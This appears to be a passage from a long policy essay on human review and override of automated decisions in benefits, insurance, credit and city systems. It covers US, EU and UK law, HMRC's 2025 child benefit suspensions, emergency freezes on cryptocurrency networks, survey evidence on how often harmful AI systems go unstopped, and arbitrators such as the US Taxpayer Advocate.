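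Arizona's health-insurance law HB 2175 has been in force since July 2026. According to Knight, it requires a medical director to individually review any refusal of a claim or prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Medical necessity is a flexible standard, so a doctor can often take account of an unusual patient without departing from the rule. However, the duty does not cover refusals on other grounds, so a refusal like Margaret Hvatum's would not require a medical director's review if it happened only because her old authorisation had lapsed when she changed insurer.

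Texas has a stricter rule. Its insurance code bars firms that review medical treatment from using automated systems to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" (quoted in Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). But a human who applies the same criteria to the same file may well make the same decision as the software.

### Colorado's right to human review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is the most detailed attempt discussed here to define a useful reviewer. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI law, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

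After an adverse decision on a loan, a home, a job, public benefits or another covered matter, a person may ask for "meaningful human review". The Act defines the reviewer as someone who:

- has authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has training in conducting the review;
- does not default to the system's output;
- can find out what the output is for, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

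This standard is more demanding than the EU guidelines, especially in requiring primary evidence. A reviewer who reads only the software's summary would not meet it. But the organisation only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the Act does not define that phrase. A company might argue that reviewing thousands of small refusals costs too much, even if one of them seriously harms someone.

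People may also ask to have inaccurate personal data corrected. That helps when a database confuses two people, but it would not help the funeral applicant, because her bank recorded her deposits accurately.

The Act's exemptions exclude many of the most urgent cases. The right to review does not apply to most health insurers and healthcare providers in Colorado, except in their decisions about employment. Other insurers count as compliant if they are subject to a separate state law on algorithms. The Act covers public benefits, but its duties apply to anyone "doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether that includes a state welfare agency.

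The Act sets no deadline for the review and does not suspend the decision during it. The state's first draft rules would have partly filled both gaps. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, an organisation would have to acknowledge a request within 10 days, finish the review within 45, and suspend the adverse outcome during the review when possible. The draft also reversed the presumption about commercial reasonableness when a refusal would severely and irreversibly deny someone a basic need. That is the closest any of these instruments comes to treating the severity of harm as a reason for individual review, but it does not determine whether the reviewer may depart from the rule.

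Even under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), help could arrive late. Organisations have 30 days after a decision to notify the person. Someone who asked for a review on the day the notice arrived might wait until 75 days after the decision for the result. The draft would require the notice to give the date on which a benefit stops or shrinks, but would not require it to arrive before that date.

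The draft may also change. The department issued a revised version on 6 October, and the rules were still not final at a public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions go beyond the statute or are unworkable. Crenshaw also asks for at least a year after the rules are final before the duties take effect.

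Someone who asks for a review and does not get one cannot sue under the Act. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) explains. Organisations will often have 60 days to correct a violation before he acts. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. The Act will be in force for only half of that year, but the sum is still very small for a law that covers lending, housing and employment statewide.

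### Deadlines, suspension and hardship

The table compares what each instrument provides on its own terms. Other laws may add to it, as ordinary appeal rights often do.

| Instrument | Who may ask for a human | Must the human have power to change the result? | Deadline | Decision suspended meanwhile? | Hardship as a ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a serious decision that software made alone | Yes, under the regulators' guidelines | One month to respond, extendable to three | No | No |
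| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Same | Implied, not spelled out | One month to respond, extendable to three | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Nobody; the duty falls on providers and users | Yes | None | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Nobody; the person can ask for an explanation | No | None | No | No |
| Canada's directive | Nobody; the duty falls on federal departments | Yes, for higher-impact systems | None | No | No |
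| California's regulations | Consumers, where a company offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Yes | 15 business days to honour an opt-out | No | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Consumers after an adverse decision | Yes | None in the Act; 45 days in the August draft rules | Not in the Act; "when possible" in the August draft | No |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Nobody; review is automatic | Yes | Before the refusal | Not applicable, as review comes first | No, only medical necessity |

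The columns for suspension and hardship are almost empty, and the deadline column is half empty. Only the column on the human reviewer's power is mostly full. Legislators have evidently worried more about powerless reviewers than about reviewers who are slow or who have to apply a harsh rule.

A reviewer may still be able to consider hardship where the hardship column is empty. None of these instruments forbids an organisation to be lenient, and the GDPR does not limit the right to contest a decision to particular grounds. General administrative law can also give a reviewer the power to consider hardship when a technology law does not, as it does in the Netherlands. But a reviewer who lacks that power under other rules cannot get it from these instruments.

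The robbed worker is the hardest case for these rights. Suppose she lives under a law that combines the strongest entries in the table, and a trained official with authority to override the software reads her payslip and the police report within days. The official can only replace the software's decision with another lawful one, so the real human decision she receives is still a refusal.

The same review could work for the funeral applicant, because the official could interpret "income" as Twala did. Someone refused because of outdated records stands to gain the most, since the reviewer only has to apply the existing rule to the correct facts. An official inside the agency can usually do little about an unlawful rule until a court strikes it down.

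### Powers to stop a whole system

Other laws let someone halt the software itself. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined forty instruments on AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. He looked for three kinds of binding requirements: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a duty to build systems so that they can be halted.

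Only seven of the forty contain any of these: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures on generative and human-like AI, two Korean framework acts, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or restricting its use. California's, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

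The survey establishes that someone who cannot get a human to look at their own case will rarely find an authority able to halt the system instead. It does not measure how many laws give people a right to a human decision. Perez left out laws whose main subject is something other than AI, did not count measures that affect a single user, and says his list is probably incomplete. Colorado's Act, one of the forty, gives individuals a right to review but has no binding stop requirement, while the AI Act has several stop provisions and gives individuals an explanation.

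The Korean power comes closest to an emergency measure. The head of any central government agency can require an operator to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the operator must comply unless it has good cause not to. Because the power is triggered by harm, the agency does not have to prove a malfunction or a broken rule. Perez doubts that it would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no dedicated body exercises it. It also stops the whole system, so it is poorly suited to helping one wrongly excluded family.

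The PAUSE Act, a California bill that the legislature did not enact, came closer to requiring a hold on an individual case. It covered companion chatbots rather than decisions about benefits or treatment. If a user twice gave credible signs of a crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot's replies to that user until a human moderator had reviewed the signs in context and decided what to do.

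## Pausing the decision while a human looks

Under the GDPR and Colorado's Act, a refusal stays in force while a human reviews it. With a hold, someone suspends the refusal within minutes or hours, before anyone rules on the merits.

A hold and a final ruling need different speeds because they involve different judgements. To rule on the funeral applicant's case, an official has to read the undertaker's invoice, work out what "income" means in the regulations and perhaps ask a lawyer. To impose a hold, the official only has to judge how badly the applicant could suffer while waiting and what problems a pause would cause. That can take minutes, and the official can lift the hold the next day if it was a mistake. If the official had to finish the legal analysis first, the applicant might go hungry. Requiring a final ruling within the hour would probably lead to more wrong decisions.

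Some cryptocurrency networks already divide the work this way. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes the response to a May 2025 theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly). The validators, who process the network's transactions, froze $162 million of the stolen assets by refusing to process transfers from the thief's addresses. The slower decision about recovering the assets went to a network vote, which passed with 90.9% of the voting stake. This case involved a theft rather than a harsh but valid rule, but the freeze kept the money in place until people had decided what to do with it, as a hold on a benefit cut would.

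### Weighing harm against delay

An arbitrator should impose a hold when

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the decision will do severe harm before the ruling, *H* is the size of that harm, and *C* is the cost of delay, including any harm that the delay does to other people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software ends a tenant's housing benefit of £150 a week and an official needs three weeks to rule. Continuing the payments costs the agency at most £450. If the tenant loses her home, the harm is equivalent to £9,000, and the official puts the chance of that at 10%. The expected harm is £900, so the official should impose a hold. The break-even probability is £450 / £9,000, or 5%. A ten-week wait would raise the cost of the hold to £1,500 and the break-even probability to about 17%, so slow rulings make holds harder to justify.

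The rule does not require anyone to show that the software made a mistake. It applies whether the tenant was wrongly recorded as having moved out, the regulation is unlawful, or a valid regulation correctly excludes her. But a hold is of limited use if the official cannot depart from a valid regulation. In that case, it gives her three weeks to look for another room but otherwise only postpones the eviction, at a cost of £450 to the agency. The estimate of *p* should therefore count only harm that the hold, or the ruling that follows, could prevent.

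In other cases the pause itself puts someone in danger. Suppose dispatch software correctly follows its priority rules and sends the only free ambulance to a man in cardiac arrest. A dispatcher takes a second call and suspects that a woman across town needs it more. Checking would take three minutes, and each minute of delay lowers the man's chance of survival by five percentage points, so holding the ambulance would lower it by 15. If the dispatcher thinks the pause has a 4% chance of saving the woman's life, the ambulance should go to the man. The dispatcher can still look into the woman's condition while the ambulance is moving, and redirect it or ask a neighbouring district for another.

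The examples differ mainly in who the delay harms. The housing agency can absorb a £450 loss and may recover it later, but the man in cardiac arrest cannot get back three lost minutes. Always pausing when in doubt would suit most benefit cuts but could kill people in emergency medicine.

### Continuing payments until a hearing

The best-known legal precedent for pausing a benefit cut is *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1970. New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before stopping their aid and let them object in writing, but gave them a hearing only after the payments had ended. The Court held by five votes to three that the Constitution required a hearing beforehand. Justice William Brennan reasoned that an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while the dispute continues, and that searching for food and shelter makes it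 harder to fight the agency.

The hearing could be simpler than a full trial, but recipients needed adequate notice, a chance to speak and to question witnesses against them, and an impartial decision-maker. In dissent, Justice Hugo Black warned that the government would rarely recover money paid to ineligible people, and that officials might respond by investigating new applicants for longer before paying them anything. His second objection is more serious for emergency arbitration, because it means holds could harm other poor people.

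Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require the same kind of hearing before the government stopped disability benefits. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error together with the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so the Court expected their loss to do less harm on average. It also considered medical reports more reliable than the disputed personal facts in many welfare cases. In terms of the hold rule, it judged both *H* and *p* to be lower. However, a disabled person with no other income can suffer more than the average harm.

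*Goldberg* mainly protects people against mistakes. The recipients said that the city had relied on wrong facts or misapplied its rules, and the Court expressly left open what kind of hearing someone is due when nobody disputes the facts. Federal rules for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, make a similar distinction. A patient who asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect generally keeps the service until the decision, though the state may seek to recover the cost if she loses. But the state may end the service sooner if it emerges at the hearing that the only issue is one of law or policy. A patient who accepts that a valid rule excludes her, and objects only to its effect on her, could therefore lose the service before her case is decided.

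These protections are also limited to preserving existing payments. The funeral applicant was asking for a grant for the first time, so she had no payment to continue. Suspending the refusal would have no practical effect unless the agency also paid her provisionally.

Interim injunctions, which are court orders that preserve a situation until trial, rest on a more general balance of harms. Under *American Cyanamid v Ethicon*, the leading English case from 1975, a judge asks whether there is a serious question to be tried, whether money could later compensate the losing side, and where the balance of convenience lies. US federal courts usually also require the claimant to show that they are likely to win. Judge Richard Posner expressed the balance as a formula in 1986. A court should grant the injunction if

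*P* × *H*<sub>claimant</sub> > (1 − *P*) × *H*<sub>defendant</sub>,

where *P* is the probability that the claimant will win at trial and each *H* is the irreparable harm that side suffers if the judge's interim decision turns out to be wrong.

This looks like the hold rule, except that *P* is the chance that the claimant is legally right, not the chance that the decision will hurt her. *P* is high for a tenant whom a database has confused with someone else. It is close to zero for the worker who was robbed on payday, unless the law contains a hardship clause, so the left-hand side is also close to zero however hungry she is. Injunctions work well for pausing decisions that rest on mistakes or unlawful rules. An agency that wants to pause correct but harmful decisions needs a test based on the harm.

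### HMRC suspended the payments first

In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, did roughly the opposite of what *Goldberg* requires. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. To find claimants who had emigrated, it compared its records with Home Office data on air passengers. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC did some preliminary checks, then suspended payments to 23,794 claimants as soon as it opened enquiries into them. It wrote to ask them for proof that they lived in the UK.

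Press reports often say that HMRC wrongly cut off 17,048 of these families. That number is an interim count of payments that HMRC had resumed by the end of December, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). HMRC later found errors in its case records, which wrongly included some cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter to Parliament. In another letter, from September, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave the latest figures: about 14,400 claimants were eligible and 9,300 were not, with about 100 cases still open on 27 July. So HMRC wrongly suspended about 61% of the claimants whose cases it had closed, rather than the 72% that the press figure implies.

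These were errors of fact. Nobody disputed that child benefit normally requires UK residence, but the passenger data recorded intended travel, whether or not people went. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other families flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and across the land border, so the data showed no return. Once HMRC had the right facts, the ordinary rule entitled these families to their money. The case is therefore evidence about the value of a hold when records are wrong, but not about how often a correctly applied rule does needless harm.

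It is also debatable whether these were automated decisions, because HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, suspended each payment. But in the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked the payroll tax records for evidence of current UK employment. For the main rollout, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. Staff were then much less likely to notice that the travel data was wrong before they stopped a payment.

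HMRC's reason for suspending payments first was that 61% of the claimants it investigated in the pilot turned out to be ineligible, and every week of continued payment to them was a loss. That argument is based only on how often the suspicion was right, and omits how much suspension harmed the other 39% and the cost of giving everyone a few weeks' notice, which is fairly easy to estimate.

At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week (£27.05 + £17.90), or about £180 over four weeks. If all 9,300 ineligible claimants had two children, paying them for four extra weeks would have cost about £1.7 million. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, so those payments would have used up less than 3% of the savings, even if HMRC recovered none of the money. Paying until the final decision, as in *Goldberg*, would have cost more, because HMRC did not confirm most of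 the ineligible cases until January or February. Twenty extra weeks would have cost about £8.4 million, or 14% of the savings.

The harm to eligible families is harder to measure. HMRC backdated their payments, but by mid-November it had finished only 76% of the cases it eventually confirmed as eligible, and it could not tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. The total may be small because few families suffered lasting losses, or because few asked, since HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress.

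Since March 2026 HMRC has given claimants at least a month to reply and suspended payments only if they do not. Those who miss the first deadline get another month to send evidence before a final decision. HMRC has also restored the employment check at the start. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so cases closed under this process involved ineligible claimants, compared with 39% in the first rollout. Giving notice may not have caused the increase, because HMRC now selects cases more carefully and the first cases to close may not be typical. But there is no sign so far that warning people has stopped HMRC from finding ineligible claims. A claimant who does not reply because she is in hospital, as Omega Young was, can still lose her payments.

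### Stopping a system and pausing one decision

HMRC was also slow to stop the exercise as a whole. It realised around the middle of October 2025 that something was wrong but did not stop opening enquiries until the end of the month. In the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October, it opened about 9,800 more, equivalent to 41% of the first rollout, according to the National Audit Office's figures. Individual holds would have been a poor remedy at that point, because the same defect was affecting thousands of families and somebody needed to halt new suspensions altogether.

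The EU AI Act treats overriding a particular output and stopping the system as separate powers. Article 14(4)(d) covers overrides, which would let a benefits officer help one claimant. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people overseeing a high-risk system must also be able to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. That power suits a situation like HMRC's in October, but people affected by the system cannot use it themselves.

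*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes an intervention from an emergency stop. An intervention is temporary and limited, and the automated process resumes afterwards. The paper's example is a driver who sees small children approaching a self-parking car. She can pause the car until they have passed, park it herself, or change a setting for this one manoeuvre, such as the distance the car keeps from obstacles.

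Decisions about people allow similar choices. In Herrmann's classification, a user may reject a result until new information arrives or a deadline passes, which is close to a hold. The user may also replace the result, or change the data or rules for that case only. An official could therefore suspend the refusal of the funeral applicant's grant, approve the grant outright, or have the software recalculate her income without the funeral deposits. The last option is useful when only one of a decision's many parts is wrong.

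A hold must also leave people in a safe condition, known as a fallback state. Cutting the power to a lift between floors stops it but traps the passengers. Similarly, if SASSA switched off its bank check without deciding what should replace it, the software might pay every applicant or none. For someone who already receives a benefit or a medicine, the natural fallback is to continue it. For a first-time applicant, the agency has to design a fallback in advance, such as a provisional grant for one month. In the ambulance example, the safest fallback is to let the ambulance keep moving.

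There is some evidence that a narrow intervention can be as effective as a broad one. Elem and Talmon examined 705 attacks on cryptocurrency systems and found that freezing particular accounts or functions contained the damage at least as well as pausing whole services or networks, and was slightly faster at the median. The cases were not randomized, however, and operators presumably choose a narrow freeze when they can already identify the affected accounts, which would make success more likely.

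### A Right-to-Override for city systems

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) gives the most detailed design for combining holds with fallback states. It covers software that controls electricity networks, heating in public buildings and traffic lights. Mushkani argues that existing laws do not fully specify who outside the organisation may interrupt such a system, what evidence they need, or what counts as a safe state.

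His system continuously calculates four measures, which he calls monitors, and compares each with a threshold:

- a disparity ratio, with an illustrative limit of 1.2;
- the predicted rate of dangerous events, with a limit of one in 10,000 hours;
- accessibility downtime for a particular group, such as the time a lift is out of service, with a limit of 30 minutes in 24 hours;
- service quality, with a minimum that depends on the service.

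The disparity ratio is a group's harm relative to its normal use of the service, divided by the same figure for everyone else. In a power shortage, a ratio of 1.2 means the group loses 20% more electricity, relative to its normal demand, than other customers.

Crossing a threshold can trigger one of three pauses. A duty engineer may stop the algorithm for up to four hours if the danger is immediate, even before the evidence is complete. A designated municipal controller may pause it for up to 72 hours when it breaches the limits on equity, accessibility or service quality. A civic board that includes community representatives may impose a hold of up to 30 days for serious and persistent problems, and must then require a plan to fix them and notify the public. Any resident may request a pause, but only the controller or the board can order the two longer ones. During a pause, the city may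 use only fallback states it has already tested.

This is a developed form of the two-speed procedure. The engineer needs little evidence because the pause is short, and the board has time to examine causes. A fixed threshold is cruder than the hold rule, though. At a rate of one dangerous event in 10,000 hours, an hour's pause is justified only if the event would be more than 10,000 times as bad as an hour on the fallback. That might be true of a gas leak but not of a minor traffic collision.

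Mushkani tested the idea in three simulations. In the first, a city has too little electricity for a day, and the ordinary controller puts most of the cuts on customers with medical or accessibility needs. In the second, a community centre lowers its heating at 20:00, although older people stay until 22:00. In the third, software controls the traffic lights on a grid of 16 junctions and favours the flow of vehicles. A pause gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle and gives buses priority on one route.

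| Simulation | Benefit of the override | Cost of the override |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity shortage | Cuts to protected customers fall from 49.72 to 14.22 MWh | Cuts to other customers rise from 26.78 to 62.29 MWh |
| Heating | Hours in which older visitors are uncomfortable fall from 2 to 0 | 77 kWh of extra energy, or 1.1% |
| Traffic lights | Median pedestrian wait falls from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds; average deviation from the planned gap between buses falls from 1.59 to 0.87 minutes | Average vehicle delay rises from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds |

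In the electricity simulation, the disparity ratio falls from 5.61 to 0.69. The protected customers account for roughly a quarter of demand, and their share of the cuts drops from 65% to 19%. The total cut is the same, so the override moves the shortage to other customers, whose cuts more than double. This may well be fair if the protected customers depend on medical equipment, but the paper's description of its results as "limited efficiency loss" understates what the other customers lose.

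The heating simulation is a good small example of a correct but harmful decision. The scheduler lowers the temperature exactly when instructed, but it has no record that older people are still in the building. A staff member who can see them overrides it. The override works because the staff member can enter the missing fact and the centre has already decided what temperature to maintain.

None of this shows that the procedure would work in a real city. All the data is synthetic. Mushkani chose the numerical thresholds for illustration, and the municipal and community organisations he consulted did not endorse them. He also designed both the ordinary controllers, one of which disadvantages the protected group, and the fallbacks, which explicitly protect it. His proof that disparity stays below the cap during a pause is valid but follows almost directly from the fact that the fallback enforces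 the cap at every step.

The simulations also leave out the hardest part of a hold, getting a person to act. The paper's algorithm applies the fallback as soon as a measure crosses its threshold, but the paper's policy text requires a controller or board to decide on the longer pauses. The results for electricity and traffic therefore estimate what an automatic switch would achieve, without accounting for how quickly an official would notice the warning or whether the official would agree to disrupt the traffic.

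### When the power to pause expires

Limits on the length of a pause stop an emergency measure from becoming permanent. Putting an expiry date on the power to pause is riskier. Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange where people deposit assets in shared pools and programs carry out the trades, did this in its second version. An emergency team could freeze a pool during a set period after launch, called the pause window, but nobody could freeze it after that.

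On 3 November 2025 an attacker used a rounding flaw to drain Balancer pools on several blockchains. Most press estimates of the loss exceeded $100 million. Balancer said many of the affected pools had been running for years and were outside their pause windows. Elem and Talmon report that a newer generation of pools paused automatically. The programs ran as written and the withdrawals passed their checks, but the code did not do what its designers intended. In the terms used here, this was a mistake rather than a valid rule with a harmful effect.

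Some of the money would probably have been lost even if the pause windows had not expired, because an attacker can empty a pool within minutes, before anyone reacts. But for the older pools, noticing the attack quickly was of little use because they could no longer be paused. People then turned to broader and slower measures. On Gnosis Chain, one of the affected networks, a board froze assets at the bridge to other blockchains in November. In December, the network changed its software to recover $9.4 million, which Elem and Talmon class as a chain-wide intervention.

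There was a sensible reason for letting the power lapse. As Elem and Talmon explain, users demand intervention in a crisis but at other times distrust anyone who can freeze their money. Emergency powers also tend to persist, as in Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948. An expiry date removes both worries, but it makes sense only if a system becomes safer with age, and Balancer's flaw was still there years later.

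Mushkani's design instead addresses the same distrust by making each pause expire after four hours, 72 hours or 30 days and requiring someone to account for it publicly. The authority to order another pause lasts as long as the system runs.

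## Who has the power to overrule

Mushkani's design lists the people who may order a pause, but most automated systems have no such list. A tenant or patient may find that nobody has the authority to help, or that the person who has it does not use it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The broadest evidence comes from Perez, who surveyed AI laws and also analysed the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400.

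The models labeled each incident using questions Perez had fixed in advance: whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether someone could feasibly have stopped it. He settled disagreements using rules that he registered after previewing 200 incidents but before applying them to the full set. AI was only incidental to the harm in 187 incidents, which left 1,213 incidents.

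Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping the system. In the remaining 241 incidents, companies stopped the system 76 times, government agencies 58, courts 41, platforms or cloud providers 34, and built-in technical cutoffs 32.

Perez classed none of the 972 incidents as impossible to stop. In 340, someone could have used an existing switch or legal power but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. The table shows how he classified what was missing.

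| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical capacity missing | Share missing legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

He gives COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as one example of missing authority. American courts kept using it for years after critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, because the judges who heard challenges did not halt it and nobody else had the job of doing so. He cites the 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot as an example of missing technical capacity. The car's cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and no legal power would have helped the driver in the seconds before the collision.

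Perez's main finding, that legal authority is usually what is missing, depends on how he classified false content. He counted deepfakes and similar material as legal gaps, although he also recorded that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance. If all 236 informational cases in the first column were counted as technical gaps instead, technical gaps would outnumber legal ones by 362 to 270. The economic figure depends less on this classification, but it may include deepfake scams as well as refused loans and benefits.

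The classification is also uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents but on feasibility in only 60%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. For feasibility, *κ* was 0.32, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement. The models closed only about a third of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. They could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they had agreed, deliberately choosing difficult ones, and changed five. He has no agreement figure at all for the split between legal and technical gaps, because he recorded it only after resolving the disagreements.

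The database collects failures, so the 80% probably overstates how often harmful systems go unstopped. Newspapers don't report a clerk quietly cancelling a harmful refusal. Perez also does not separate mistakes, unlawful rules and valid rules with harmful effects, and he mostly studies whether someone stopped a system, not whether someone helped one person. The Robodebt entry shows how stopping a system differs from helping one person. He counts a 2019 court order that set aside one woman's debt as a stop, although the government had already abandoned the unlawful method that produced the debt.

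The 340 incidents in which nobody used an available stop show that authority is not enough. Perez gives an example from outside AI, in which any rider could have stopped an escalator but none was responsible for doing so. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later.

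### Five kinds of arbitrator

An organisation can give the job of overruling automated decisions to any of several bodies. The ratings below are generalisations, so a particular body may do better or worse.

| Arbitrator | Authority | Independence | Knowledge of the case | Speed | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker in the same agency | Corrects the file; departs from a rule only if the law and managers allow it | Low | Has the file and can phone the person | High, unless overloaded | A manager |
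| Independent officer inside the agency | Orders other departments to act, within the law | Medium | Has agency records and hears the person's account | Fairly high | The agency's head and sometimes the legislature |
| Expert panel | Usually covers one type of decision | Medium to high | Understands the subject but sees only the file | Medium | The body that appoints it |
| Elected emergency council | Broad, often over the whole system | High towards management, lower towards voters | Understands the system but rarely the person | High, once enough members agree | Voters |
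| Judge | Binds the agency and can strike down an unlawful rule | High | Knows what the parties present | Low, except for interim orders | Higher courts and the public |

People who can easily learn the facts of a case tend to be less independent. A caseworker could phone the funeral applicant, ask about the deposits and understand the answer within minutes. But the caseworker reports to a manager who may have a target for refusals. Managers at the Polish jobcentres discouraged advisers from overriding decisions. A judge has no such manager but learns about the funeral only if the applicant can bring a case.

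The best choice of arbitrator also depends on what went wrong. A caseworker can correct a mistake most cheaply, but an unlawful rule has to go before a judge. When a decision is correct but harmful, the arbitrator's rank matters less than the grounds on which they may overrule it. Without a hardship clause, a judge would have to turn away the robbed worker just as the caseworker did.

A court order also works only if whoever controls the system carries it out, and that party may resist. A US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Perez writes that Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, restricted where the links could appear and added a warning screen. The judge held the company in contempt, and an appeal court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy. This was a competition dispute between companies, and a benefit claimant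 would be much less able to return to court each time an agency complied only in form.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, a person shown in an intimate image published without consent can ask a platform to remove it without first getting a court order. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request. The company that published the image therefore makes the first decision, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission.

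### The US National Taxpayer Advocate

The National Taxpayer Advocate is an independent officer within the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The Treasury Secretary appoints the Advocate, who sends reports to Congress without first showing them to the IRS.

Section 7811 of the tax code, in the U.S. Code's *Taxpayer Assistance Orders*, lets the Advocate issue a binding order if a taxpayer "is suffering or about to suffer a significant hardship" because of how the IRS is administering the tax laws. Significant hardship includes any of the following:

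- an immediate threat of adverse action;
- a delay of more than 30 days in resolving a problem with the taxpayer's account;
- significant costs, including professional fees, if the taxpayer gets no relief;
- irreparable injury or a long-term adverse impact if the taxpayer gets no relief.

None of these requires the taxpayer to prove that the IRS made a mistake. But in addition to hardship, regulations issued in 2011 require that the law and the facts support relief, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

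The National Taxpayer Advocate can order the IRS to release seized property, to stop or refrain from an action, or to take one that the law permits, and can set a deadline. Suppose IRS software correctly identifies an unpaid tax bill and issues a levy (a legal seizure) on a bank account holding a man's rent money. The levy passes every formal check, but the tax code separately requires the IRS to release a levy that is causing economic hardship, so the Advocate can order its release. The man can then pay his rent, though he still owes the tax.

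A bank must also hold levied money for 21 days before sending it to the IRS, which gives the Advocate time to act. But the man cannot spend the money during those 21 days, so he could lose his home even if the hold works as Congress intended.

The Advocate can correct mistakes and enforce hardship clauses already in the tax code, but it cannot create new ones. Suppose a woman misses the legal deadline for claiming a refund because she was looking after her dying father. The code extends the deadline for some people whose own illness prevents them from managing their finances, but not for carers like her, so the Advocate cannot order the IRS to pay the refund, however badly she needs the money.

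Advocates can resolve some cases without an order. An IRS memorandum distinguishes the statutory power to issue orders from powers that successive IRS commissioners delegated to the Advocate, which let staff resolve many routine problems themselves. When staff lack the power to fix a problem, they can send the responsible department an Operations Assistance Request, which the IRS staff manual chapter *TAS Taxpayer Assistance Orders (TAOs)* lists alongside the orders. Counting only orders would therefore understate how many people the office helps.

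The Advocate's independence is limited because the IRS Commissioner or Deputy Commissioner may change or rescind an order. Whoever does so must give the Advocate written reasons, and the Advocate must tell Congress about orders that the IRS failed to honour in time. These requirements don't prevent a commissioner from cancelling an order for a bad reason, but they make it difficult to do so without others finding out.

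### The US National Liver Review Board

The US waiting list for liver transplants deals more directly with correct but harmful decisions. Software ranks most adult patients by their MELD score, which runs from 6 to 40 and estimates from blood tests how likely a patient is to die within three months without a transplant. Someone with liver cancer can have nearly normal blood tests and therefore a low score. If the patient waits behind people with higher scores, the tumour may grow until a transplant can no longer help. The ranking is then calculated correctly but fails in its purpose of treating the most urgent patients first.

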